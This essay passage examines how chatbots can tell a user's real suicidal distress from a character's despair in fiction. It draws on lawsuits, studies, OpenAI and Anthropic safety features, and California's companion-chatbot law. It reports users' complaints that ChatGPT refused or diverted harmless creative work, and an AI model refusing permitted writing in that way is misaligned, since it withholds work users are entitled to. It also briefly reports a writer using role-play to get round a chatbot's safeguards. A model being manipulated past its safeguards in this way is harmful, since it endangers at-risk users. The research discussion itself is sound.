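J.M. Coetzee, Michael Chabon and other writers had asked the court to go further and adopt a very strong presumption that a poem is not a true threat. The justices declined, pointing out that someone can write a plain death threat in rhyme. They also saw no contradiction in treating the narrator as a fictional character while accepting that the poem reflected George's own feelings. They called the school "amply justified" in taking action, and Justice Baxter wrote in a separate opinion that the authorities would have been remiss not to respond.

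The case only partly supports the second view. The court protected George from punishment for a poem, but it did not tell the adults around him to ignore it. These decisions have different consequences, since a wrongful conviction takes away a teenager's liberty, whereas a conversation with a school psychologist takes up an afternoon. A chatbot could likewise help with a dark poem and not report its author, while still taking some interest in how the author is. George was also a minor, so the reasoning applies to how to read poetry, but not to what adults in particular are owed.

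The writers described dark poetry as an extension of the work of Sylvia Plath, John Berryman, Robert Lowell and other confessional poets. The comparison is a good argument that the genre is literature, but it gives little reason to think the people who write it are safe, since Plath and Berryman both died by suicide.

### The routing complaints of autumn 2025

Soon after Altman promised to treat adults like adults, some adult users began to complain that ChatGPT was not doing so. OpenAI had started moving certain messages from the model a user had chosen to a more cautious one. The Decoder reported that the company first presented this as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress", and that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then described a much wider trigger. Turley wrote on 28 September that the system might switch models when conversations "touch on sensitive and emotional topics" (reproduced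 in Willison, 2025). The switch was temporary and worked message by message, and ChatGPT would identify the active model if asked.

The wording matters a great deal to a novelist, because nearly every scene in a tragedy touches on something emotional, but few involve a user in acute distress.

TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* quotes a user who objected to "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers". On OpenAI's forum, a fiction writer reported in *GPT-4o Keeps Switching to Other Models* that ChatGPT kept replacing the model whose tone they relied on. In *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, a subscriber months into a project wrote that ChatGPT now blocked almost everything, though it had allowed intense but non-explicit scenes until a few days earlier. A user complained in *New content filters are crippling creative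 writting and narrative role-playing* that a character could no longer lift his spouse because this counted as romantic.

The petition *Bring Back Full Creative Freedom in ChatGPT*, which objected on behalf of adult writers and role-players, lists "emotional processing" alongside storytelling among the things people use ChatGPT for. This complicates the case for leaving writers alone, because at least some of the people defending their fiction were also using the chatbot to work through real feelings. They may well have found that valuable and disliked a sudden change of model partway through, but it is harder to say that their stories had nothing to do with them.

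OpenAI kept the system but adjusted it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), on 3 October 2025 the company updated GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, to respond better to distress. It then began sending sensitive parts of conversations to that model instead of to slower reasoning models, if the user had selected automatic switching or a non-reasoning model. Users still had to ask which model was answering. In February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, which ended the complaints about being switched away from it, although the writers had wanted to keep using it. A March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant was meant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats, but the release note does not mention fiction.

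None of this shows how often ChatGPT refused harmless stories. People whose scenes ChatGPT accepted had little reason to post, and forum readers can't see the prompts behind a complaint. A proper test would send a model several hundred harmless stories on dark subjects, checked beforehand for details someone could use to cause harm, and count refusals, lectures and unwanted crisis messages separately.

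Broader tests measure this only indirectly. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, uses short questions that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). In March 2026 OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of scenarios that check its models against the Spec, and reported compliance by section. The October 2025 Spec puts the instruction to go along with creative requests in a section on objectivity, so that section's score would mix refusals of fiction with unrelated faults, such as political bias.

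### What a scene needs

A chatbot that treats every adult's fiction as fiction will also do so when someone at risk says their request is for fiction, as the Raines allege their son did.

Defenders of the second view can borrow the first view's solution, which is to write the scene without operational detail, meaning detail that a reader could act on. How much a story loses by this is easiest to judge with a harmless subject. Suppose a novelist wants a scene in which a widower bakes his late wife's bread for the first time:

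> He propped her card against the kettle and followed it as far as the second line, where a butter stain had blotted out the ink. After that he guessed. The dough stuck to his wedding ring. The loaf came out flat, and he had cut a slice for each of them before he put the second plate back.

| Detail | Use to the story | Use to a baker |
|---|---|---|
| The stain on the card | She baked this often, and he can no longer ask her how | None |
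| The dough on his ring | He still wears it | None |
| The second plate | He forgot, for a moment, that she was dead | None |
| The amount of flour, the oven temperature, the rising time | Almost none | Nearly everything |

The passage leaves out everything in the last row, and few readers would miss it. The same goes for most scenes of violence or suicide. Readers are usually moved by what the character notices and what happens to the people left behind.

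Some fiction is worse when an AI keeps dangerous procedures vague. Much of the pleasure of a heist novel, or a story about a stranded engineer, comes from following the procedure. The writer will have to research the dangerous details elsewhere or accept the vagueness, which is a real loss but seems a tolerable one.

The rule is also harder to apply over many drafts than in a single reply. A user can keep asking for a slightly more realistic scene until it includes all the missing steps. To prevent this, the chatbot has to judge the whole current draft, not just the latest change.

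Leaving out the detail doesn't help a user who wants no instructions and has given a character their own despair. This user just gets a well-written next page, which may not be a bad thing. In George's case, the Youth Law Center, a legal advocacy group, argued that encouraging students to express their feelings teaches them to write about those feelings instead of acting on them. It also argued that such writing lets adults intervene early. Adults can do that only if someone considers that the writing might be true. A chatbot that never considers this helps the user express their feelings but doesn't provide the chance for early intervention.

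The user playing the sailor had mentioned, out of character, that they no longer sleep or answer their friends. On Searle's account, this was an ordinary assertion, so the user is committed to its truth. Under the second view, the chatbot can therefore treat everything the sailor says as fiction and still ask the user about their sleep and their friends.

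## The view that the whole conversation shows who is speaking

The third view is that a chatbot should judge the whole conversation, because the messages around an ambiguous line are often clear. The user's remark about sleep and friends came half an hour before the sailor's line, so a chatbot that judged only that line would miss the remark. The chemistry student's line sounds alarming only to someone who hasn't seen the evening of revision before it.

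Earlier messages can also reveal that a person asking for a story is in danger. Adam Raine's parents allege that he had already told ChatGPT about his own suicidal thoughts. If he had, anyone who had read those messages would have had little reason to believe that he was asking for a story.

Professional risk assessors also combine signs. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a British government analysis of reviews into domestic homicides. In six of the reviews, practitioners said considering earlier risk assessments together might have changed the judgment. In some cases the police had looked only at the latest incident.

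*SuiChat-CN* (2026) presents 13,312 excerpts from public Chinese group chats, with expert-checked labels for suicide risk. Language models judged the risk less accurately without the surrounding messages, and signs of high risk emerged only after several turns.

### Telling the author from the character

People who hold this view look at how the user relates to the story, as well as at how dark the story is.

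| Cue | Why it may point to the author | Why a novelist in no danger might do it |
|---|---|---|
| The story shifts from "she" to "I" | The user may have stopped keeping the character at a distance | Many novels have a first-person narrator |
| The character has the user's name, job or family | The user may be describing their own life | Novelists often borrow from their own lives |
| The user was in distress before the story began | The plot can't be the source of a feeling that came before it | The distress may have passed, or writing may be a way of coping with it |
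| The user wants something practical, such as a complete farewell letter | The letter would work outside the story, whereas a scene may need only a line or two of it | Some novels consist entirely of letters |
| The user loses interest in the plot | Someone who no longer cares what happens to the other characters may not be writing for readers | The user may be stuck on one difficult scene |

A change is usually more informative than a fixed feature. A story told in the first person from the start reveals little about its author, but a user who has written "she" for an hour and then slips into "I" may be speaking about themselves.

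These cues are plausible, but it would be hard to measure how well they work, because a researcher would need stories by people known to be in danger and similar stories by people known to be safe. The cues are also better evidence of whose feelings are in the story than of whether that person is at risk. George wrote in a note that his poems described him, which is about as clear as a cue can be, and the court still found that he had not made a criminal threat.

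### Adding up the cues

Since one cue rarely settles the matter, a chatbot has to combine several. The standard method is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds, the number of people in danger compared with the number who are not. Each cue has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the cue is among people in danger than among everyone else. Multiplying the starting odds by these ratios gives the new odds:

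odds after two cues = starting odds × ratio for the first cue × ratio for the second cue

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in 1,000 adults who ask a chatbot for help with a story is in danger. Before the story begins, one user says they feel hopeless, which is 20 times more common among people in danger. The user then asks for the heroine's farewell letter and supplies their own job, street and sister's name, which is 10 times more common among people in danger.

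| What the chatbot knows | Odds of danger | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The user wants help with a story | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| The user also mentioned feeling hopeless | 20 to 999 | About 2% |
| The user also wants a farewell letter with their own details | 200 to 999 | About 17% |

Without the earlier remark, the request for the letter would have raised the probability of danger to only about 1%. Interrupting every such user would be hard to justify at 2%, when 49 out of 50 are in no danger. At 17%, about one in six is in danger, and most people would want a friend to say something before helping with the letter.

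Evidence that the user is only writing should also count. If people in danger are one-fifth as likely as people who are only writing to ask about chapter length and the sister's motives, those questions would lower the chance that the user is in danger from 17% to about 4%. A system that looks only for warning signs would ignore those questions.

### When one cue makes another more likely

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the cues are independent both among safe users and among users in danger. This would mean that a safe user who has mentioned hopelessness is no more likely than any other safe user to ask for the letter, which is doubtful. Someone who has had a terrible month may give a character the same terrible month because writing about it helps, and be in no danger.

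In a hypothetical group of a million users, 1,000 are in danger. Of those, 400 mention hopelessness, and 40 of the 400 then ask for the letter. About 20,000 of the safe users also mention hopelessness. If 1% of them then ask for the letter, that makes 200 people, and the probability that a user who does both is in danger is 40 in 240, or 17%. But if feeling hopeless makes safe users three times as likely to put themselves into a story in this way, 600 of them ask for the letter, and the probability is 40 in 640, or about 6%.

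Counting one fact several times causes a bigger error. A user who mentions the same bad month in three messages has given roughly one piece of evidence. If a system multiplied the odds by 20 for each message, it would put the probability of danger at 89%.

Signs of trouble seem to cluster in conversations. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) looked for risk factors for psychological harm in 6,237 chatbot replies from 705 conversations. A factor that appeared in one reply tended to recur in the next, and different factors tended to appear together. The factors were in the chatbots' messages, not the users', so the comparison is only suggestive.

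The simple sum can also be too low when cues are dependent, since two cues may be more worrying together than their separate ratios imply. A chatbot doesn't normally do this arithmetic, but it can make the same mistakes when it forms an impression of a user.

### What the Partnership on AI says about who needs help

The Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose partners include companies, universities and civil society groups. In March 2026 it held a workshop with AI developers, clinicians and people with experience of suicide and self-harm. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer written for the workshop, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) ask how developers can tell who needs help.

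Saltz and Leibowicz draw on clinical practice, in which risk assessment combines what a person says, their circumstances and their past behaviour. The strongest predictors are past suicide attempts and self-harm. Most AI systems have no record of these and no safe way to ask for a medical history, so a chatbot may lack the most important evidence. Saltz and Leibowicz add that risk is a spectrum and that people can move in either direction along it, sometimes within one conversation. An estimate of someone's risk may therefore be wrong an hour later.

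Even specialists cannot predict suicide with any certainty. The primer quotes Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, three or four die by suicide over the next couple of years. "In danger" in the worked example therefore has to mean that somebody needs attention now, not that anyone can forecast what they will do.

Some of the clinical signs help little in fiction. Saltz and Leibowicz list feeling like a burden, feeling cut off from other people, and using more personal pronouns and emotional words, but a competent novelist will give a despairing character all of these. Cues from comparing the character with the user are more promising, because good writing alone doesn't produce them.

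The primer offers little on creative cases. Its closest example is the writer Django Ellenhorn, who has described using role-play and a research pretext to get round a chatbot's safeguards while he was having suicidal thoughts. Saltz and Leibowicz use this to show how safeguards fail, but they don't say how a chatbot might have recognised that he was asking for himself. They leave detailed guidance to later work. Partnership on AI's later resource, *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, still lists detection across contexts and cultures as a challenge.

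Clinicians also disagree about when the evidence becomes sufficient. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), clinicians labelled the turn at which risk began in a set of conversations. When at least two agreed that a conversation contained risk, they chose the same turn in 61.3% of cases. Developers may therefore have no agreed moment at which to train a model to respond.

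### OpenAI's safety summaries

In May 2026 OpenAI announced two changes to ChatGPT that put much of this view into practice. The company trained the model to notice warning signs that build up within a conversation and to consider them when answering later requests. An ordinary question may need a more careful answer if the same person has already said they want to hurt themselves or somebody else.

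OpenAI also introduced safety summaries, which carry such information from one conversation to another. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short, factual note about the earlier conversation. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses it only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary, how much history to include and how long to take it into account. With this context, ChatGPT can try to calm the situation, withhold details or suggest a safer alternative.

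Suppose a user writes on Monday that they see no reason to go on. On Wednesday they open a new chat and ask for a fictional heroine's farewell letter. Without a summary of the first chat, the second contains only the request for the letter.

OpenAI tested the changes on difficult conversations that imitated high-risk situations and reported how much more often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response.

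| Where the risk built up | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| Across conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

OpenAI gave no baseline rates, which makes these numbers hard to interpret. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 20% to 30%, or from 60% to 90%. ChatGPT would still fail in most of the difficult cases after the first change but in only a tenth of them after the second. OpenAI also didn't say in the announcement whether any of the test conversations contained fiction.

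In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters especially for fiction, because a summary could record that the user wanted to die when a character had said so. That false summary would still seem highly relevant to safety, and the AI would start a later chat with it but would not have the story that could correct it.

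OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preference between responses with and without the summaries in everyday chats. That is reassuring for most users, but it is weak evidence about novelists who write about suicide, because they probably account for a tiny share of those chats.

### Long conversations

A long conversation contains more evidence, but models do not always use it. Peart and colleagues tested this with three mental health support workers. They scripted a 21-message conversation in which a user asks for help with everyday tasks and mentions five troubling things in passing, either all in the last message or spread through the conversation. The nine scenarios concerned depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, and two of the support workers judged how strongly a chatbot should respond in each.

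When the five signs appeared together, four models (DeepSeek V4, GPT-5.5, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.3) responded as strongly as the support workers wanted in 26% to 59% of conversations. When the signs were spread out, the same models did so in only 3% to 6%. Claude Opus 5 dropped by only 10 percentage points, to 87%, and Claude Sonnet 5 by 9, to 59%. The support workers expected almost the same responses when the signs were spread out, though one of them accepted a weaker response in one scenario.

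The standard was demanding, which explains some of the very low scores. GPT-5.5 suggested support in 71% of the conversations with scattered signs but met the full standard in only 3%. The researchers scored only the final reply, so a model that had recommended a doctor ten messages earlier got no credit. They also tested the models without system prompts or the extra safeguards used in products. OpenAI's reported gains could still be real, since its training focused on acute danger and none of the five signs amounted to a crisis by itself.

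In *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to showing where chatbots lose the evidence. They wrote eight conversations in which a user's suicide risk rises over five messages, and tested each on ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. The chatbots directed the user to suitable help in time in 10 of 24 cases when they saw only the current message, and in 12 of 24 in an ordinary conversation. When the researchers gathered the user's statements into one prompt and told the chatbots to consider all of them, they did so in 21 of 24.

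So the statements contained enough evidence, but on average it helped little in an ordinary conversation. The gap between the ordinary and gathered versions was largest for Doubao and absent for ChatGPT. The sample was small, and the explicit instruction may account for part of the difference.

One possible remedy is to have a separate model read the user's messages together, instructed to consider all of them. For role-play, that model would also need the chatbot's messages. If it saw only the user's side, it would read the sailor's lines without the captain's, and could mistake a line of dialogue for a plain statement.

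In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) asked 49 models and eight clinicians to classify statements, some of which contained suicidal ideation. The researchers inserted the statements up to 200 turns into transcripts, including those of real psychotherapy sessions. The models became less accurate as the conversation went on, while the clinicians did not. Eight of the nine proprietary models still outperformed the clinicians at 200 turns.

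The content of the earlier conversation mattered more than its length, and adversarial text caused the largest drop in accuracy. Repeating the instructions recovered a median of 89% of the lost accuracy in the therapy transcripts, but only 38% after one kind of jailbreak. A well-timed reminder may therefore help keep a model accurate during a long, sincere conversation, but do less when a user has been weakening its safeguards.

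### One sad remark and every later story

Suppose a user says in March that nothing seems worth doing, feels better by April, and starts a murder mystery in June. If a chatbot still multiplied the odds by 20, it would treat the mystery as a possible confession. Time limits on safety summaries should reduce this problem, but OpenAI does not say what the limit is. Its announcement also mentions no way for users to see or correct a summary.

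The problem can also arise within a single conversation. Peart and colleagues warn that a model trained to connect scattered signs might start interrupting people who mention one late night. They recommend testing models on mild remarks that don't indicate distress, even when taken together.

Users may also say less about their distress if mentioning it has unwelcome consequences. Saltz and Leibowicz report that many people avoid disclosing suicidal thoughts because they fear involuntary hospitalisation. A novelist has much less to fear from a chatbot, but she might still stop mentioning bad days if one honest remark made it wary of her fiction for weeks. The approach relies on such remarks, so applying it heavy-handedly would gradually remove the evidence it needs.

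A chatbot can avoid some of this by letting an old remark affect how closely it pays attention, but not which stories it will write. It could help with the June mystery as usual and reconsider only if something new pointed to the user, such as a victim with the user's name and job.

### Privacy

Judging a whole conversation requires a company to draw conclusions about the user's mental health, and it must also store conversations if it wants to judge several together. Hanson, in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, points out that this conflicts with data minimisation, the principle that companies should keep as little personal data as they can. Laws in Washington and Connecticut restrict the use of health information that a company infers about a person. If the user is a novelist, the inference might also be wrong, and the company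 would then hold a sensitive record that describes a fictional character.

According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, a user can open a chat that stays out of their history and can turn off personalisation, but ChatGPT may still use limited safety information from earlier conversations. Those conversations may therefore affect how ChatGPT responds to a dark story, even if the user opened a temporary chat to give the story a fresh start.

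Peart and colleagues suggest a safeguarding mode that users would switch on themselves, after learning that the system would store and reuse what they said about their wellbeing. This would respect privacy much better, but it would miss people who never thought they would need it, and probably many who were trying to hide their distress behind a story.

### The sailor's earlier remark

Trouble sleeping and withdrawing from friends are two of the five signs in Peart and colleagues' depression scenario, so on this view the user's remark should raise the chatbot's concern. The sailor's line should raise it only slightly more, because a shipwrecked sailor has good reason not to want to be here tomorrow, and a user in no danger could easily write the same thing. The user had given most of the evidence half an hour earlier, while speaking out of character, and the chatbot could have asked about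 it then without interrupting the story.

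## The view that the model should ask, or offer help either way

A chatbot that can't tell whether a user is pretending does not always have to find out, because some replies are right, or nearly right, in both cases. Broadcasters use the same approach when they show a helpline number after a drama about suicide. They don't know which viewers are in danger, but the number may help those who are and takes a few seconds of everyone else's time.

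The fourth view applies the same reasoning to chatbots. If one option works out at least as well as the others whether or not the user is in distress, the choice does not depend on how likely distress is. A helpline notice does not quite meet this condition, since a novelist who is well would be better off without it. But the argument only requires the loss to be small, as it is for a banner and would not be for a call to the police. The argument would still hold if nobody could judge sincerity from text, whereas the case for relying on the whole conversation would be much weaker.

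A chatbot company can act on this view by placing an offer of help beside the story, or by having the model ask the user directly.

### A notice beside the story

Anthropic's classifier on Claude.ai shows a crisis banner for fiction centred on suicide or self-harm as well as for apparent suicidal ideation. Anthropic's published protocol adds the case of a user asking how to help someone else in distress. The banner directs users to helplines they can phone, text or chat with. ThroughLine, which maintains a network of helplines in more than 170 countries, chooses the ones for each user's region.

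If the banner also appears for fiction, the classifier only has to detect whether a conversation is about suicide. The hardest judgment, whether the despair belongs to the user or to a character, is no longer needed. In the earlier example of 1,000 conversations that mention suicide, a banner on every one would reach all 100 people in real distress, and 900 others would see a banner they didn't need.

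In *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, Anthropic says it would "rather offer support when it's not needed" than miss someone who needs it. Users can dismiss the banner, which then stays hidden for about two hours, and their accounts aren't affected whether or not they use it. They may also see a link to a digital safety plan from Koko, a non-profit, which might suit someone who would never phone a stranger. The plan is a short personal list of warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact, and it takes about five minutes to make.

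OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes a similar message, worded "Help is available" or "Just checking in". The message can appear because of what the user types or because of a page they are viewing in OpenAI's Atlas browser.

Claude can continue the scene while the banner offers help, but the banner might never appear for the shipwrecked sailor. The sailor's line isn't plainly suicidal and the story is about a shipwreck, so the classifier could reasonably flag neither. A system that treats fiction and fact alike still has to recognise the subject, and a person who hides their distress in a story may hide the subject too.

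### California's law on companion chatbots

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) legally requires some companies to give such notices. It covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. This may include some general-purpose chatbots.

An operator can't offer a companion chatbot without a protocol to stop it from producing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The protocol must include referring the user to a crisis service if "the user expresses" suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

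The law doesn't mention fiction or role-play. If a novelist's heroine wants to die, on a narrow reading only the character has expressed suicidal ideation, but on a broad reading the words alone are enough. A company that fears a lawsuit has good reason to choose the broad reading, since showing an unnecessary notice does it almost no harm. The duty to prevent "suicide content" could cause writers more trouble, because a literal reading might cover a chatbot's retelling of *Romeo and Juliet*, though legislators probably didn't intend that.

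The exception for video games applies only if the game's chatbot sticks to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A game like AI Dungeon, where players can bring up almost anything, would probably not qualify.

From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis notices they issued. The law limits the reports to that number and descriptions of the operators' protocols, so the reports will not show how many people used a notice or how many notices were false alarms.

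### Do people use the offer?

Helplines seem to help the people who call them, but showing someone a helpline helps only if they use it. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that crisis hotlines reduce callers' immediate risk, but that few people use a hotline when a website shows it to them out of context. *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) noted that little research had examined whether young people use the hotlines that social media platforms show automatically. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives helpline usage figures on its help page.

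The Netherlands' suicide prevention helpline has an online test that lets visitors check, without giving their names, how severe their suicidal thoughts are. About 3,800 people a month take it. About 70% score as having severe thoughts, yet fewer than 10% continue to the page about contacting the helpline. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with people who had severe thoughts and little wish to make contact. Participants were shown a list and chose what was putting them off. One group then read a message addressing that reason, and the other read standard advice. Everyone could then choose between an "exit" button and a "helpline" button.

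Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those with the tailored message chose the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those with the standard advice. Tailoring did not increase clicks, although it did make people rate themselves as more likely to get in touch later. The rise from under 10% to about a third suggests that a direct button helps more than better wording, but that comparison was not randomised, and more than a third of the participants dropped out before the end. Participants had also chosen to visit a suicide prevention website, so the figure could be much lower for people who see an unrequested banner beside a story.

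There is even less evidence on whether people tire of these notices. In *Safety Hotline Messages Triggering Harm Instead of Preventing It*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that automatic hotline messages appeared when they were only writing about their own past, and that the messages "escalate distress and anger". One complaint can't show how common this reaction is. But a novelist who works on a book about suicide for five hours a day could see Anthropic's banner three times a day, or 180 times in 60 working days. By then they would probably dismiss it without reading it, even on a day when they needed it.

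### Stepping out of the story to ask

A direct question is harder to overlook, and the chatbot may learn something from the answer that it can't learn from the story. Suicide prevention courses already teach lay people to ask. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, describe one called Question, Persuade, Refer, which teaches trainees to raise the subject of suicide openly, encourage the person to accept help and connect them with it.

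In a role-play, the chatbot would have to leave its character before asking. Suppose the user's sailor has just told the chatbot's captain that he doesn't want to be here tomorrow. The chatbot could finish the captain's reply, leave a blank line and write in brackets: "I'm stepping out of the story for a moment. You mentioned earlier that you've stopped sleeping and stopped answering your friends. Are you having any thoughts of suicide yourself? We can carry on with the story whatever you say."

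The user might answer that it has been a rotten month at work and the sailor is just being dramatic. The chatbot could say that the month sounds exhausting and ask whether any of those friends know about it. It could then continue the story by having the captain hand the sailor a lamp and ask him to share the night watch. If the user instead wrote "I don't know, maybe a bit of both", the chatbot could pause the story and ask whether they were safe right now and who could be with them.

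The question refers to what the user said about themselves, not to the sailor's line, which any sailor might say. It names suicide because a vaguer question, such as "Are you all right?", is easy to answer with "fine". It also includes a promise that the story will continue, so the user doesn't need to lie to protect it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells models never to ask about intent as a way of deciding whether to refuse. This question follows that rule because the answer doesn't affect whether the model refuses a request.

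If the answer is yes, the next question matters too. In *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (Psychiatric News, 2021), the psychologist Joseph Obegi says that clinicians tend to go straight to a risk assessment when a patient discloses suicidal thoughts. He would prefer that they ask what is causing the person so much pain. *Are you having thoughts of suicide?*, a survey of 306 students who had had suicidal thoughts, partly supports him. Worries about stigma were the most common barrier to an accurate answer, while students who wanted emotional support and understanding found it easier to be honest.

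### Check-ins in live role-playing games

Players of live role-playing games act out their characters in person, sometimes for days. When a player is sobbing on the floor, the other players often can't tell whether they are acting or in real trouble.

Many role-playing groups check on players with a signal called the OK check-in, which the game designer Maury Brown described in 2016. One player silently makes the "OK" sign to another. A thumbs-up in reply means the scene can continue. If the other player gives a thumbs-down or a wavering flat hand, the first player helps them leave the scene. Treating an uncertain answer as a request for help makes sense for people who find it hard to say that they are struggling.

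Other signals let players protect themselves. In some games, a player can say "brake" to ask that the scene go no further in its current direction, or "cut" to stop it. In some tabletop games, a player can tap a card marked with an X to remove something from the story without explaining why.

These signals work partly because players agree on them beforehand, so nobody takes one as a reprimand. A chatbot could also agree on signals with the user at the start of a dark story. People who role-play in text often put out-of-character remarks in double brackets, and the chatbot could suggest that either of them use these to step out of the story. It could also treat "I don't know" as players treat the wavering hand.

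The comparison has limits. A fellow player can see the other person's face and walk with them to a quiet room. Designers created these signals mainly to protect players from the game, whereas the user in the sailor example may have been in trouble before the story began. Stopping the story would then do little to help, and might take away the one thing they were enjoying.

### Does asking about suicide do harm?

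Some doctors fear that asking patients about suicide might encourage suicidal thoughts. In a survey of 170 German primary-care physicians, 23% said they would not assess suicide risk in depressed elderly patients for this reason. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) cites this survey and reviews 13 papers published between 2001 and 2013. None of the 13 found a statistically significant increase in suicidal ideation among people who had answered such questions.

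In one of the larger studies, the 1,172 high-school students who answered questions about suicide had significantly lower distress scores than the 1,170 who did not. The review's other positive findings require more caution because several papers tested telephone counselling or an educational programme, and any benefit could have come from that help rather than from the question.

Later meta-analyses also found no sign of harm. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2017) covered 13 articles and found no significant negative effect. Blades, Stritzke and colleagues analysed 18 studies in *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (2018). They found a very small fall in suicidal ideation, about an eighth of a standard deviation, and a lower likelihood of suicidal behaviour. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues pooled eight studies that compared people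 who were asked with people who weren't. They found no significant effect on suicidal behaviour, self-injury or distress, but wanted more good randomised trials before drawing a firm conclusion.

A study can also miss a real effect because it is too small. Shaughnessy summarises a trial in which 28.0% of one group and 24.1% of the other later said they had felt that life was not worth living. The difference was not significant, but the trial was designed to detect a 50% increase in suicidal ideation and could easily have missed a smaller one.

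Even if asking does no harm, it may not help. *Does Suicide Risk Screening…Actually Reduce Suicide?* (Smith, 2023) summarises a review in which suicide screening, followed by various interventions, did not reduce suicidal ideation or attempts. It may have increased attempts, though the evidence was very limited.

Repeated questions may be harder on people than a single one. In *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, Kivelä, Fiß and colleagues (2023) sent questions to 82 people with current suicidal ideation four times a day for 21 days. Their mood ratings showed no effect from the questions. But looking back, 22% said taking part had worsened their mood, and 18% said it had affected their suicidal thoughts. People with more severe symptoms were more likely to report these effects.

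Spangenberg, Spahn and colleagues (2026), in *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, interviewed 16 people who had answered similar questions over a long period. Some said the prompts occasionally triggered or intensified suicidal thoughts, but the researchers found no evidence that the prompts had triggered suicidal actions. One plain question during a role-play therefore seems unlikely to do harm, but asking every few minutes is much harder to justify. All of this research involved people who had agreed to join a study or were receiving care, and none of it tested a chatbot that interrupts a story.

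### How much a "no" tells the chatbot

In *How Common is Recent Denial of Suicidal Ideation*, Obegi (2021) reviewed 22 papers and found that about half of people with suicidal ideation denied it in interviews. About half of those who died by suicide had denied it in the week or month before their death. In one study he reviewed, nearly 60% of the people who reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them by telephone less than 24 hours later.

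*Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) combined 71 studies of about 4.7 million people assessed for suicidal ideation, 5,811 of whom later died by suicide. In the table, sensitivity is the share of people who died by suicide who had expressed ideation when assessed. Specificity is the share of everyone else who had not expressed it. Predictive value, also called precision, is the share of people expressing ideation who later died by suicide.

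| Where the studies took place | Sensitivity | Specificity | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All settings | 41% | 86% | 1.7% |
| Psychiatric settings | 46% | 81% | 3.9% |
| Other settings, such as general practice | 22% | 96% | 0.3% |

About three in five of the people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal ideation when someone assessed them. Outside psychiatric settings, which are probably closer to a chatbot's user base, the figure was nearly four in five. Not all of them were hiding something, because suicidal thoughts can come and go within days and the studies that supplied the predictive values followed people for nine years on average. The results also varied widely from study to study. Obegi's figures cover a much shorter period but are not much more encouraging.

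The low predictive value mainly reflects how rare suicide is. Of every 1,000 people who expressed suicidal ideation, about 17 died by suicide during the follow-up, so a chatbot shouldn't treat a "yes" as a prediction of suicide. McHugh and colleagues still think mental health professionals should ask about suicidal thoughts, because a patient who says yes is communicating something important about their distress.

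In the farewell letter example, a "yes" would change the odds much more than a "no". The chatbot had put the odds that the user was in danger at 200 to 999, or about 17%. Suppose that half of the people in danger would answer "no", as Obegi's review suggests, and that nearly everyone who is safe would too. A "no" then halves the odds to 100 to 999, which still leaves a 9% chance of danger. A "yes" would make danger very likely, because few people who are safe would say it. The question is therefore worth asking mainly because the user might say "yes". After a "no", the chatbot can return to the story, but it should still watch for anything new the user says about themselves.

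People may be more honest with a chatbot than with a doctor. *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours* (2023), a meta-analysis of 94 studies, estimates that 45.9% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour had told someone, and finds that disclosure was more common in writing online than in speech. Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had used AI in a mental health crisis and found that some had turned to it because they feared burdening others. But these respondents had already chosen to confide in a chatbot and may not resemble people who mention their distress only through a character.

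### Interruptions that spoil the story

A badly timed question can ruin a scene. If a chatbot asked about suicide whenever a character despaired, it would interrupt a tragedy in nearly every chapter, and the user would soon switch to another chatbot.

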